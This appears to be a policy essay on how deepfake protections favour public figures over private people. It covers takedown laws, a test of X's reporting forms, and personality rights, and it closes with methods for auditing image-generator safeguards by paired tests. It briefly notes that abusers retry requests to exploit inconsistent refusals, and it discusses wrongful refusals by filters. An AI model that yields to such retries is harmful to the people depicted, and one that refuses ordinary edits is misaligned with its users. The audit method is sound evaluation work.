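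In September, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Act, receiving 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He had also threatened many victims with violence, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting a single fake.

### Finding the fake

A film star's staff can search for her name every day, and YouTube's likeness detection can search for her face, but a schoolteacher usually learns of a fake by chance. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a victim may first learn of the abuse from a casual search, a friend or a stranger. Some victims then pay for a scanning service or a lawyer.

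Late discovery can keep a fake online far longer than the legal deadline does. Suppose the star's agency finds a fake six hours after somebody posts it and files a request an hour later. With a 48-hour deadline, the fake is online for at most 55 hours. The teacher finds out about hers after three weeks and needs two days to find the right form and fill it in, so under the same deadline hers could be online for up to 25 days. If the law cut the deadline to two hours, the maximum time online would fall by 84% for the star's fake and by only 8% for the teacher's.

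Since February 2026, India's rules have required platforms to act within two hours of a complaint about nude or sexual images of a person, or about impersonation, including doctored images. The rules therefore cover some fakes that the American law doesn't. That month, the British government announced a plan to require removal within 48 hours of a report. It also said victims should have to report an image only once, which might help a schoolteacher more than a shorter deadline would.

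Fast removal still matters for someone who finds a fake early. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to new online content peaks within about 30 hours, so a platform could meet a 48-hour deadline and still remove the image after most viewers have seen it.

### Filing a request

The request itself is free and fairly simple. Playboy's website, for example, asks for four things in Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*:

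- a signature
- enough information to find the image, such as its web address
- a brief statement, made in good faith, that the person did not consent to its publication
- contact details

An authorized representative can file the removal request, so a star can leave it to her lawyer and a teacher can ask a friend. Neither woman has to prove that she is well known or that the image has cost her money.

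The second requirement is a problem if the victim can't see the image. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, notes that many sexual deepfakes circulate through disappearing messages in private groups. A teacher may know that her pupils are passing around a fake of her but be unable to tell the platform where it is.

Finding the right form can also take time. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19 and found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all except Apple's App Store. On Bluesky, users had to select "Adult content" first and seemed unable to report without an account. A woman who has left a platform because of the abuse may therefore have to rejoin to report a fake.

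Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms further down search results. Some paid help may leave victims worse off. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold relief from sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The agency alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities. A frightened teacher searching alone is probably less likely than a star's lawyer to know whom to hire.

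### The 2024 test of X

Before the Act, a victim's chances of getting a fake removed could depend on which form she used. Li and colleagues tested this on X with AI-made pictures of five women who did not exist, each shown nude from the waist up. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person.

They posted each picture ten times, for a total of 50 posts from ten new accounts. They waited at least ten days, partly to give X a chance to act without a report, and then reported every post in the name of the invented woman. They filed half of the reports through X's form for non-consensual nudity and half through its form for copyright infringement.

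| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | Never removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The 25 reports in each group were not fully independent, because X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the pictures of one woman within minutes. But even if we count only the five posting accounts in each group, a split this complete would occur by chance less than one time in 100.

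The test has other limits. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which the invented women didn't have, so some real victims may have fared better. The posts averaged only eight views, and X might have reacted faster to a fake that was spreading. All five women were young, white and unknown, so the test can't show whether X treated famous people differently.

The law is the most likely explanation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. X's ban on non-consensual nudity was only its own policy, and X faced no federal penalty for ignoring reports.

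Copyright is still a poor substitute for a law about intimate images. It usually belongs to whoever took the picture, so a schoolteacher may hold the copyright in a selfie that an abuser altered but not in her school portrait. A film star often doesn't hold the copyright in press photographs of herself either, though a studio or photographer might complain for its own reasons. Heise's *Study* notes that some companies file copyright notices for a fee that not every victim can afford.

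Filing a copyright report can also be dangerous. X's form required a street address, and X passed the complainant's details on to the person who had posted the image. A star can give her lawyer's address, but a teacher who files for herself might be sending her home address to her abuser.

### What has changed since the test?

Federal law now sets a deadline for platforms to act on NCII reports, and X has added a "Take It Down Act" option to its reporting menu. The Act also requires platforms to remove identical copies that they know about. When Li and colleagues reported one of two identical posts in 2024, X left the other up, even when the same account had posted both.

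*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Li's conclusion from the test: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The results support this for X in 2024. They don't show how well the new law works, and nobody seems to have published a similar test since May 2026. Indicator checked whether the forms existed, not whether platforms removed the images within 48 hours.

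### When the platform refuses

If the image is still up after 48 hours, the victim can report the platform to the FTC. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) explains the process. The FTC can investigate and seek penalties, but only the platform can take the image down, so enforcement may improve the platform's later behavior without helping this victim now. The Act doesn't let her sue the platform herself.

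A film star can also apply pressure by having her lawyer write to the platform's legal department or her publicist call a reporter. A private person may just have to keep trying. Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, spent eight and a half months trying to get fake images of herself off Snapchat before the Act existed, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article on a campaigning website. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims, who found platforms' reporting systems hostile, opaque and ineffective. So few interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they help explain why many victims give up.

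Going to the police is free, but they may not pursue the case. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026) reports that police closed the case of a British woman whose intimate photographs appeared online.

The victim can also sue the person responsible, if she knows who it is and a suitable law exists. Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student, learned that a family friend had made sexual fakes of her and about 80 other women. As far as she knew, he had broken no law. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those who make or distribute them. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026 but that it has stalled in the House. The bill will expire if the House doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

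The bill might be especially useful to private people, because their abuser is more often someone they know, such as a former partner. But a victim would still need a lawyer. A lawyer might work for a share of the damages, but probably not if the defendant is a former partner with no savings.

### Which laws protect whom?

A nude fake, a fake advertisement and a fake affair can all do serious damage, but different laws apply to them.

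| Law or proposal | What it covers | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Nude or sexual images, whoever they show | Anyone who finds the image |
| Copyright | Use of the original picture | Whoever took the picture |
| Right of publicity, in many US states | Commercial use of a person's name, face or voice | People whose endorsement has a market value |
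| NO FAKES Act, a US bill | Realistic digital replicas of a voice or likeness, sexual or not | Anyone on paper, but especially performers |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | Realistic imitations of a person's face, body or voice | Anyone on paper |

The right of publicity shows how a law can apply to everyone but mainly serve celebrities. If a company uses a film star's face without permission to sell perfume, she can claim the fee she would have charged. A teacher's face has no comparable market price, and a boy who fakes a nude of her usually isn't selling anything.

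The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not preempt state laws on intimate images, so a victim may have more rights in one state than in another. She may need legal advice to learn what those rights are.

The European Union's December 2026 ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent is meant to stop fakes before they are made. If it works, there will be fewer fakes to remove, but it sets no fixed deadline for removing those already online.

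### Stopping copies

After a platform removes an image, the same image may turn up elsewhere. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes each platform responsible for known identical copies on its own service, but the victim has to send a new request to every other platform. Li told Hindi that the law "still leaves survivors doing the work", including searching for the images and starting again when they reappear.

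Famous people have far more copies to deal with. Paris Hilton, who is campaigning for the DEFIANCE Act, says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. If each of 100,000 images needed its own ten-minute request, reporting them all would take a full-time employee more than eight years. Hilton also told Congress that, of the 156 women her team counted among its members, 83 had sexual deepfakes online. If her team's own count is even roughly right, these women's power and staff haven't been enough to get rid of the fakes.

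A schoolteacher may have only five copies to report, but she has to report each one herself. Hash matching can find identical copies for her, but Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn warns in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims may struggle to keep up with newly generated images. Pfefferkorn still expects the law to do a lot of good, because many victims fear that anyone who looks up their name will find the images.

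Some websites exist to host abusive fakes and are unlikely to remove them on request. The companies that keep these sites online may be easier to reach. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reports that Cloudflare, Google and Proton were among the dominant infrastructure providers for sites dedicated to abusive content. If one of these companies stopped serving a site, thousands of fakes of both public figures and ordinary people could become harder to access at once. The site might move to another provider, but its owner would then have to spend time and money, rather than the victims.

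### Would a personality right help people who can't afford to sue?

In November 2026 the actors Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen signed an open letter asking for "personality rights", according to TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*. These rights give people legal control over the use of their face, voice or other features.

English law has no general right of this kind. A celebrity can sue for "passing off" over a fake endorsement, but she must show that the fake misled the public and that she has a commercial reputation, which few private people have.

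A broad personality right could therefore help private people as well as actors. Suppose somebody posts a realistic fake of a married teacher kissing a colleague in a hotel lobby. Both are fully dressed, so intimate-image laws don't apply. Nobody is selling anything, so a right of publicity may not help, and the teacher doesn't own the copyright in the source photograph. She might be able to sue for defamation, but a personality right would let her object to the fake itself.

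She would still have to enforce it. Suppose, with invented figures, a lawsuit costs $50,000 and the court awards the fee the person normally charges for the use of their face. A film star who charges $1 million can easily afford to sue. The teacher has never charged anyone, so she could win the case and still be $50,000 out of pocket.

Existing personality rights have worked well for some famous people. In 2023 a court in Delhi ordered people to stop misusing the name, face and voice of the actor Anil Kapoor, including with AI. A single order against many offenders is very useful to someone whose likeness appears all over the internet, but few private people could pay for the case.

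A new right would help the teacher much more if she could use it without going to court. The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove unauthorized replicas once notified, and Denmark's proposal would let people demand removal. Fixed damages would also help, because she would not have to prove that her face had a market value. Without these provisions, a new right would mostly benefit people who already have lawyers.

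### False claims and satire

The main objection to fast removal is that platforms will take down lawful images. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. A platform has 48 hours to decide, faces a large penalty if it wrongly keeps an image, and has immunity if it removes one in good faith.

Suppose a platform thinks a removal request has only a 10% chance of being valid. If it expects a $53,088 penalty every time it wrongly refuses, leaving the image up costs it about $5,300 on average, while removing it costs almost nothing. The FTC doesn't seem to have fined anyone yet, so the actual pressure is weaker, but it still favors removal.

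Copyright law gives people a formal way to contest a takedown notice against material they posted, and it penalizes knowingly false claims. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules include neither protection. Pfefferkorn worries particularly about false reports against trans people and against sex workers who willingly share their own images. Most of them are also private people who can't count on having a contact at the company to get their posts back.

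She is also concerned about political speech. In a speech to Congress in 2025, Trump said of the bill, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". The bill covers only sexual images, which protects most political satire and reporting, including a fake video of a president dancing or taking a bribe. That limit would not clearly protect a realistic nude caricature of Trump, or a news report that shows part of a fake to expose it.

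This objection is stronger against a personality right that covers fakes without nudity. Both the NO FAKES Act and Denmark's proposal make exceptions for parody and satire, but a moderator would have to decide quickly whether a video qualifies. India's two-hour deadline for impersonation leaves even less time. A prime minister's staff could send hundreds of complaints about mocking videos, and the people who posted them might not have the time or money to contest the complaints.

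Laws against the tools themselves raise a related problem. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, arguing that it was unconstitutional. Techdirt strongly criticized Grok but agreed with xAI that the law was far too broad.

No good public estimate exists of how often platforms remove lawful images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Pfefferkorn wants companies to include these removals in their transparency reports. Figures on how many requests companies receive and reject, and how many removals they later reverse, would help show whether false claims are common. Lawmakers could reduce the harm from wrongful removals without lengthening the deadline by letting people appeal after a removal and penalizing those who knowingly file false requests. A fake image of a schoolteacher would still come down within 48 hours, and a cartoonist whose lawful work was removed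 could get it restored.

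## When is unequal protection fair?

Unequal protection can be fair if the people who get more of it are in more danger, or if protecting them also protects others. Companies give both reasons for their tiers of protection, but these reasons often justify a smaller or more temporary tier than the one they built.

### Reasons to protect public figures first

Public figures may be targeted more often than other people. When YouTube gave officials, candidates and journalists early access to likeness detection, its vice president Leslie Miller told Axios that the risks of AI impersonation were "particularly high for those in the civic space". Protecting the people who are targeted most often does the most good per person covered.

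This is an argument for protecting people at high risk, who aren't always the most famous. In Shultz's audit, women in EU parliaments were far more likely than men to appear on deepfake pornography sites. A list based on that risk would put a little-known woman ahead of a famous male minister. It might also include a girl whose classmates have already made one fake nude of her, since they still have the photographs. YouTube started with top creators, and its vice president Amjad Hanif said most of what the tool had found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". That is weak support for putting these creators first, though it doesn't prove they were safe.

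Another argument is that a fake of a candidate can mislead a whole electorate, and voters can't vote again when they learn the truth. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which examined two major elections, found that the law, concern for reputation and social context helped limit deceptive fakes of candidates, and concluded that social and technical factors together could largely contain them. Evidence from two elections can't rule out a damaging fake in another, so extra checks on realistic fakes of candidates still make sense, especially just before a vote. But fame isn't quite the right test here either, because a fake of an unknown local official announcing that a polling station has moved could also cause people to lose their votes.

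Audience size is an argument for speaker privilege because wrongly removing a post affects more readers when the account is widely followed. The Oversight Board noted that freedom of expression includes the right to receive information. But a large audience also increases the harm from a post that breaks the rules.

Suppose a flagged post has N potential readers and a probability p of breaking the rules. Hiding a harmless post costs each reader b on average, and leaving a forbidden one up does h of harm per reader. The expected costs are:

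- hiding the post: (1 − p) × b × N
- leaving it up: p × h × N

The size of the audience, N, doesn't affect which choice is better, as long as the harm from each grows in proportion to it. A larger audience does make a wrong choice more harmful, so a large following is a good reason for faster and more careful review, but not for leaving posts up by default in the meantime.

Some safeguards also have to start with a group small enough to verify. YouTube checks the identity of everyone who enrolls in likeness detection, because a stranger who enrolled a woman's face could use the tool to find videos of her. That is a good reason to limit the size of a trial, but not to choose famous people for it. Ten thousand volunteers chosen by lot would be just as small a group, and they might reveal faults that celebrities would not.

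When YouTube opened its deepfake detection tool to all creators, a spokesman said that beginners would get "the same level of protection" as creators who had been uploading for a decade, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. A month earlier, however, YouTube had opened the tool to celebrities "regardless of whether they have a YouTube channel", according to its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), while other people needed a channel. Talent agencies could perhaps vouch for their clients, but the exception shows that the tool could work for people without channels.

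### Reasons to distrust tiers

One objection to tiered protection is that it often gives the most help to people who can already defend themselves. A face filter may save a film star's lawyer some work, but it might be a schoolteacher's only protection. The objection is weaker for public figures who have no staff.

Companies may also treat commercial value as a measure of need. Before YouTube opened likeness detection to adults generally, it offered the tool to members of its Partner Program, who need at least 1,000 followers and enough viewing time to qualify. Axios explained that AI clones threatened creators' businesses. A creator who makes a living from her face could indeed lose more income to a clone than most people would. But a teacher who loses her job over a fake nude also loses her living, even though she brings YouTube no advertising revenue.

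People can't contest a list they don't know about. In 2022, Meta did not tell users who reported a post that its author was on a cross-check list. In May and June of that year, an average of 35% of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Oversight Board. One good reason for secrecy is that naming a protected dissident could endanger her. The Board's proposal to mark listed accounts publicly therefore exempted human rights defenders unless they chose to be marked. A company can also publish its criteria without naming anyone.

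Companies that hear mainly from powerful people are likely to fix mainly those people's problems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* notes that Google had designed its Veo 3 video generator to avoid the likenesses of celebrities and historical figures. OpenAI strengthened Sora's safeguards after an actor and his union complained, whereas a schoolteacher with the same complaint would have had to fill in a form. In 2022 Meta told the Board that it had yet to define which groups its enforcement treated too harshly or too leniently, so it had no systematic way to find the people it was failing.

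Powerful people may also use their influence to stop mockery. After OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr., Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* imagined President Trump pressuring AI companies until half of their image generators mocked only Democrats and the rest refused to show real people. This is speculation, but a list of protected faces would make it easier for companies to give in to such pressure.

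### Why American libel law favors private people

American libel law gives private people more protection than public figures. The leading case, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), began with a magazine article about Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer representing the family of a young man killed by a policeman. The magazine, which published the views of the anti-communist John Birch Society, falsely claimed that Gertz was a "Leninist" who had helped to frame the policeman, and falsely implied that he had a criminal record.

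A jury awarded Gertz $50,000. The trial judge set the verdict aside because the article concerned a public issue and Gertz had not proved that the magazine knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only public officials and public figures have to prove this. States may let private people win damages by proving less, such as that the publisher was careless, but must require some fault by the publisher. The Court found that Gertz was not a public figure and ordered a new trial.

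The Court gave two reasons for the distinction. Public figures usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a lie more effectively. Most have also sought a prominent role and accepted the scrutiny that comes with it. The Court gave the second reason more weight, and concluded that private people were both "more vulnerable to injury" and "more deserving of recovery".

Both reasons support stronger target protection for private people against deepfakes. A schoolteacher would find it harder than a film star to get a denial heard, and did not choose a career that invites public comment. But the star's advantage is limited because, as the Court noted, a reply seldom undoes the harm of a lie.

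Protecting public figures can restrict open criticism, which makes it harder to decide how much protection they should get. In *Gertz*, the Court accepted that its rule would deny compensation to many public figures who deserved it, because publishers who had to guarantee every fact might censor themselves. A filter that blocked every picture of a senator would similarly restrict criticism by blocking cartoons of her in prison clothes. But a fake nude of the senator adds almost nothing to a debate about her record, and an actress who accepted reviews of her films did not accept pornographic fakes. The reasoning in *Gertz* is therefore compatible with strong protection for everyone against sexual fakes and fraud, and it supports extra protection for private people against ridicule that a politician should have to tolerate.

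Facebook adopted a similar distinction for bullying. Klonick (2018) explains in *Facebook v. Sullivan* that bullying usually means repeated abuse of a weaker person by a stronger one, but moderators couldn't judge relative power from a post. The company decided to remove posts that private people reported as bullying them, but not posts about public figures, so that users could still criticize "the president or a person in the news". Moderators decided whether someone was a public figure by looking for their name on Google News.

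That test could deprive people of protection just when they needed it. In November 2014 a stranger tweeted a photograph of a young man named Alex bagging goods at a Target store. Within days he had more than 250,000 followers, and death threats and made-up stories soon followed. The Supreme Court had assumed that people who became public figures against their will would be "exceedingly rare", but Klonick argues that the internet has made them common. She also points out that anyone can now publish a reply, but getting people to notice it has become harder.

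Under American libel law, a publisher can't turn someone into a public figure by defaming her. Platforms need a similar rule, because otherwise a person could lose the protections of a private person when a viral deepfake of her puts her in the news. Meta partly addresses this with an intermediate category for people who became famous against their will.

### Four standards and one budget

Fair protection could mean at least four different things:

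- the same rule for everyone
- the same chance that a safeguard blocks an attempt
- the same residual risk, here the number of successful fakes per person
- priority for the people who are worst off

These standards can conflict. Suppose a company that makes an image generator wants to reduce sexual fakes and can afford only one new safeguard. It could add a celebrity face filter covering 10,000 listed public figures, or it could add a consent check, asking users for evidence that the person in any uploaded photograph had agreed to its use.

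The numbers in this example are invented. Each public figure faces 50 attempts a year, mostly from users who type a name. The 100 million private people face an average of 0.02 attempts each, always with an uploaded photograph. Existing filters block 80% of attempts against either group. The face filter would raise this to 98% for public figures. The consent check would stop half of the fakes that start from an upload and would otherwise succeed. Uploads account for all the successful fakes of private people and a tenth of those of public figures.

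| | Now | Face filter | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts blocked, public figures | 80% | 98% | 81% |
| Attempts blocked, private people | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Fakes per public figure per year | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Fakes per private person per year | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| All fakes per year | 500,000 | 410,000 | 295,000 |

Applying the same rule to everyone can have very unequal effects. OpenAI appealed to equal treatment when it defended its opt-out list, which did little for private people. If fairness means the same rule for everyone, the company should choose the consent check, which treats a photograph of a film star exactly like one of a schoolteacher.

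If fairness means that abuse is equally likely to be blocked for both groups, the company should buy neither safeguard, because the block rates are already equal and either purchase would create a gap. If it had to buy one, the consent check would leave the smaller gap, nine percentage points instead of 18. But equal block rates can't be the only test of fairness, because by that test the company should do nothing rather than prevent 205,000 fakes a year. This problem is similar to what philosophers call the leveling-down objection, that a strict demand for equality can count against a change that harms nobody.

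Equal residual risk favors the face filter. A public figure now suffers 2,500 times as many fakes as a private person. The filter would cut that ratio to 250, while the consent check would raise it to 4,750. But followed strictly, this standard would require the company to keep spending on celebrities until their risk was as low as everyone else's, even though most victims are private people.

Giving priority to the worst off can support either choice. If we count fakes, public figures are worst off, since each suffers ten a year. But a sixteen-year-old who has no lawyer and has to sit in class with the boys who made one fake of her may be worse off than an actress with ten. The effect on someone's life seems to matter more than the number of fakes, which favors the consent check. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* also gives some weight to vulnerability, since it combines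 equal treatment regardless of status with stronger protections for under-18s.

None of the four standards is based on which safeguard prevents the most harm in total. The consent check prevents more than twice as many fakes as the face filter. The filter would still prevent more harm if the average fake of a public figure did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as one of a private person, but nobody has good evidence on that ratio.

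On these numbers, the consent check looks like the better choice against sexual fakes, because a single fake can do lasting damage to a private person. But the check would inconvenience every honest user who wants to edit a family photograph. Against fake endorsements, the company should probably choose the face filter, which would also protect viewers.

### Public importance or commercial value?

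The Oversight Board judged cross-check by a human rights test, which it takes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty binds governments, but Meta has voluntarily committed itself to respecting the rights in it. A restriction on expression has to pass three parts of the test:

- **Legality:** the rules are clear and accessible.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction serves a recognized purpose, such as protecting other people's rights.
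- **Necessity and proportionality:** it is the least intrusive way to achieve that purpose.

The Board found problems with cross-check on all three. The system was opaque, and Meta's measures of success suggested that its motives were largely commercial. On proportionality, the Board objected to the uneven lists and to leaving flagged posts up by default.

The test fits awkwardly because cross-check delays restrictions instead of imposing them. But the Board also considered the people attacked in posts that stay up during the delay. They may speak less freely as a result, so leaving a post up can also limit expression.

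The Board concluded that special review should depend on the public importance of what people say, not their commercial value. Those eligible would include journalists, officials, candidates, human rights defenders and people whose posts Meta often removes by mistake. The Board said Meta could also include business partners, but should give them a separate queue or lower priority so that they do not compete with these users for reviewers. It accepted that a large following can indicate public interest, but did not want fame to be the only criterion.

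Public importance is harder to measure than advertising revenue. Klonick reports that some Facebook employees asked "newsworthy to whom?" because they feared that American users' views would prevail over those of people in other countries. The Board wanted civil society groups to help identify people for the lists, and specialized staff to make the decisions. Under its proposal, the teams that lobby governments could nominate people but not decide. Someone would still have to judge whether a minister was important enough to list, but it would no longer be an employee whose job includes maintaining good relations with that minister.

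### When is a tier defensible?

A tier needs a stated reason tied to risk, and it should cover only what that reason justifies. Scammers rely on famous faces, which justifies Meta searching for celebrities in scam advertisements but would not justify searching only for celebrities in sexual deepfakes.

The criteria should be public, so that people can check whether they qualify and then apply. For speakers' lists, the Board also wanted at least two people on different teams to approve each addition, a review at least once a year and outside audits. Lists of protected faces need similar checks.

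Companies should also provide a path to wider access. If a company calls a tier a trial, it should say what result would lead it to include more people, and by when. YouTube largely met this condition with likeness detection. If a company has a good reason to exclude some people, as YouTube does with children's face scans, it should protect them in another way.

Finally, the company should measure how well it protects the people it leaves out. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that in the model's standard mode, the safeguards caught 658 of 685 forbidden images in a test, or 96.1%. This figure combines all kinds of forbidden content and isn't broken down by who was depicted. If 85 of the images had been fakes of private people and all 27 misses were among them, the safeguards would have caught only 68% of those fakes but 100% of everything else. A company that found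 such a gap should extend the protection or spend the money on a safeguard that covers more people.

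## How can outsiders measure whether protection is equal?

An outsider can test an AI tool by sending it matched requests that differ only in whom they depict, then comparing the results. This test could check the promise of equal treatment in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. On social media platforms, outsiders also need to test how quickly the company acts on reports. They need a company's own data to answer some questions, such as how many people try to make fakes.

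### Designing a paired test

The auditor first decides who counts as a public figure and writes down the rule before seeing any results. Including a middle group, such as local councillors and minor influencers, is useful because protection may weaken gradually as people become less well known.

A test should use a harm that the company forbids for everyone. OpenAI's rules allow more drawings of a senator than of a schoolteacher, so a test using cartoons would measure the rules rather than the safeguards. A realistic fake endorsement of a made-up product would work better. Each forbidden request also needs a harmless counterpart, such as putting the same person in front of a plain blue background. The people in the photographs must have agreed to take part, because OpenAI's terms require consent for uploads and refusing a request without it isn't a mistake.

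The auditor then writes requests that are identical except for the target. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, did this for text. They turned harmful requests from an existing dataset into 800 templates with a gap for the target, then filled the gap with each of 41 groups, such as Canadians or Muslims, to make 32,800 prompts. An auditor of image tools can swap photographs instead, keeping the wording, account type and country constant. The requests should go out in random order, because a company may change its filters during the test.

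An audit should run each request several times. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) asked two image tools to change the apparent race and sexual orientation of people in photographs, and repeated identical requests five times. Google's tool was mostly consistent, but OpenAI's sometimes refused a request and sometimes carried it out. An abuser can exploit that inconsistency by trying again. If each try independently has a 20% chance of producing a fake, five tries have a 67% chance of producing at least one. An audit should report how often a tool blocks a single try and how often it blocks all five.

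Finally, people or software grade the results without knowing which group each came from. This is hard with pictures, because a grader will recognize a film star. One solution is to have face-matching software check that the result shows the same person as the original photograph, while a human grader sees the picture with the face blurred and judges whether it breaks the rules.

The auditor also has to check that answers are graded correctly. Khorramrouz and Levy had two outside annotators label 500 answers and compared these labels with their automatic ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of bias in language models, used 504 human-labeled answers for the same purpose. It also counted "soft refusals", in which the model avoids a request without openly declining it, for example by asking for clarification. If an image tool returns a harmless picture or a picture of somebody else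 instead of the one requested, that should also count as a block.

### Why one error rate isn't enough

The audit produces two rates for each group:

- recall = forbidden requests blocked ÷ forbidden requests sent
- wrongful refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests sent

It then compares the groups:

- recall gap = recall for public figures − recall for private people
- wrongful refusal gap = wrongful refusal rate for public figures − wrongful refusal rate for private people

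Suppose a tool blocks 98% of forbidden requests about public figures and 90% of those about private people, a recall gap of eight percentage points. If the tool wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests about each group, it is better at protecting public figures. If it instead wrongly refuses 40% of harmless requests about public figures, it may just be refusing many requests about anyone it recognizes. Extending that approach to private people would close the recall gap, but it would also stop many people from editing their own family photographs.

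A single accuracy score that combines both kinds of error can be misleading. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake detectors, gives the example of a program that labels every picture a fake. It scores 79% for accuracy because most of the test pictures are fakes.

### How a total can hide a gap

In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard "instant" mode, 27 of the 685 forbidden images (3.9%) got past both the prompt filter and the image filter. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown by who was shown, so the breakdown below is invented but has the same total.

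| | Forbidden images | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 1.5–4.1% |
| Private people | 85 | 12 | 14.1% | 8.3–23.1% |
| Total | 685 | 27 | 3.9% | 2.7–5.7% |

In this example, the filters miss fakes of private people more than five times as often as fakes of public figures. The interval for private people is wide because there are only 85 images, but it doesn't overlap with the one for public figures, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

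The overall result looks good mainly because 88% of the test images show public figures. If 95% of real attempts targeted private people, the same filters would miss about 13.5% of forbidden images. OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI's figures contain a real example of a misleading total. Its "safe output" score, the share of all test images that were either harmless or caught by a filter, was 99.1% in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before drawing. But the filters caught 96.1% of the rule-breaking images in instant mode and only 87.5% in thinking mode. The safe output scores were close because the thinking model turned most of the harmful requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22% in instant mode.

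An outsider can't see the images a filter blocks, so a paired test measures the whole system, including cases where the model itself responds to a harmful request with a harmless image. The overall result matters most to the person shown, but the filters' recall (the share of harmful images they catch) is also useful because it shows how much protection would remain if users found a way to make the model produce harmful images more often.

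OpenAI has broken down its results before, but by type of harm. In tests of 4o image generation based on outside testers' conversations, OpenAI reported that the full system accepted 85.6% of legitimate requests overall, but only 79.5% in the category for violent, abusive and hateful images. The overall figure therefore understated how often the system wrongly refused requests in that category. The category for illicit instructions had only 25 examples, too few to rule out frequent failures.

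The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has nine categories, and OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The published percentages imply that the main model's filters caught about 99% of forbidden sexual images and 94% of those in "Other". Outsiders can't tell how much of the 94% reflects fakes of real people. Neither this card nor the one for Images 2.0 gives a rate of wrongful refusals.

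OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) came closer to what is needed. It reported that the safeguards blocked 98.4% of forbidden sexual content that used a person's likeness and 96.0% of sexual content that didn't, and it also reported wrongful refusals for both. The next step would be to report the likeness results separately for public figures and private people.

### How many requests are enough?

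Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between 97% recall for public figures and 93% for private people. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the chosen size, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The number of forbidden items needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.97 and p₂ = 0.93, the required sample size is 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0016, or about 460 per group. Detecting a smaller gap requires a much larger sample, such as about 1,500 per group for 97% against 95%.

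A company measuring its filters would need many more prompts than that, because most test prompts don't produce a forbidden image. At the rates in OpenAI's test, 460 forbidden images would take about 2,100 prompts per group in instant mode and 6,900 in thinking mode. An outsider testing a very good system also needs many prompts. If the system returns forbidden pictures for 1% of requests about public figures and 2% of those about private people, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 requests per group. A test of this size is practical. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, sent 1,809 prompts to each of 14 image models and tried to get two pictures for each prompt.

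Repeating a request adds less information than sending a new one. If the auditor sends 100 requests five times each and the repeated answers have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 results provide only about as much information as 167 independent ones. Similarly, a thousand requests involving the faces of five volunteers mainly show how the tool treats those five people.

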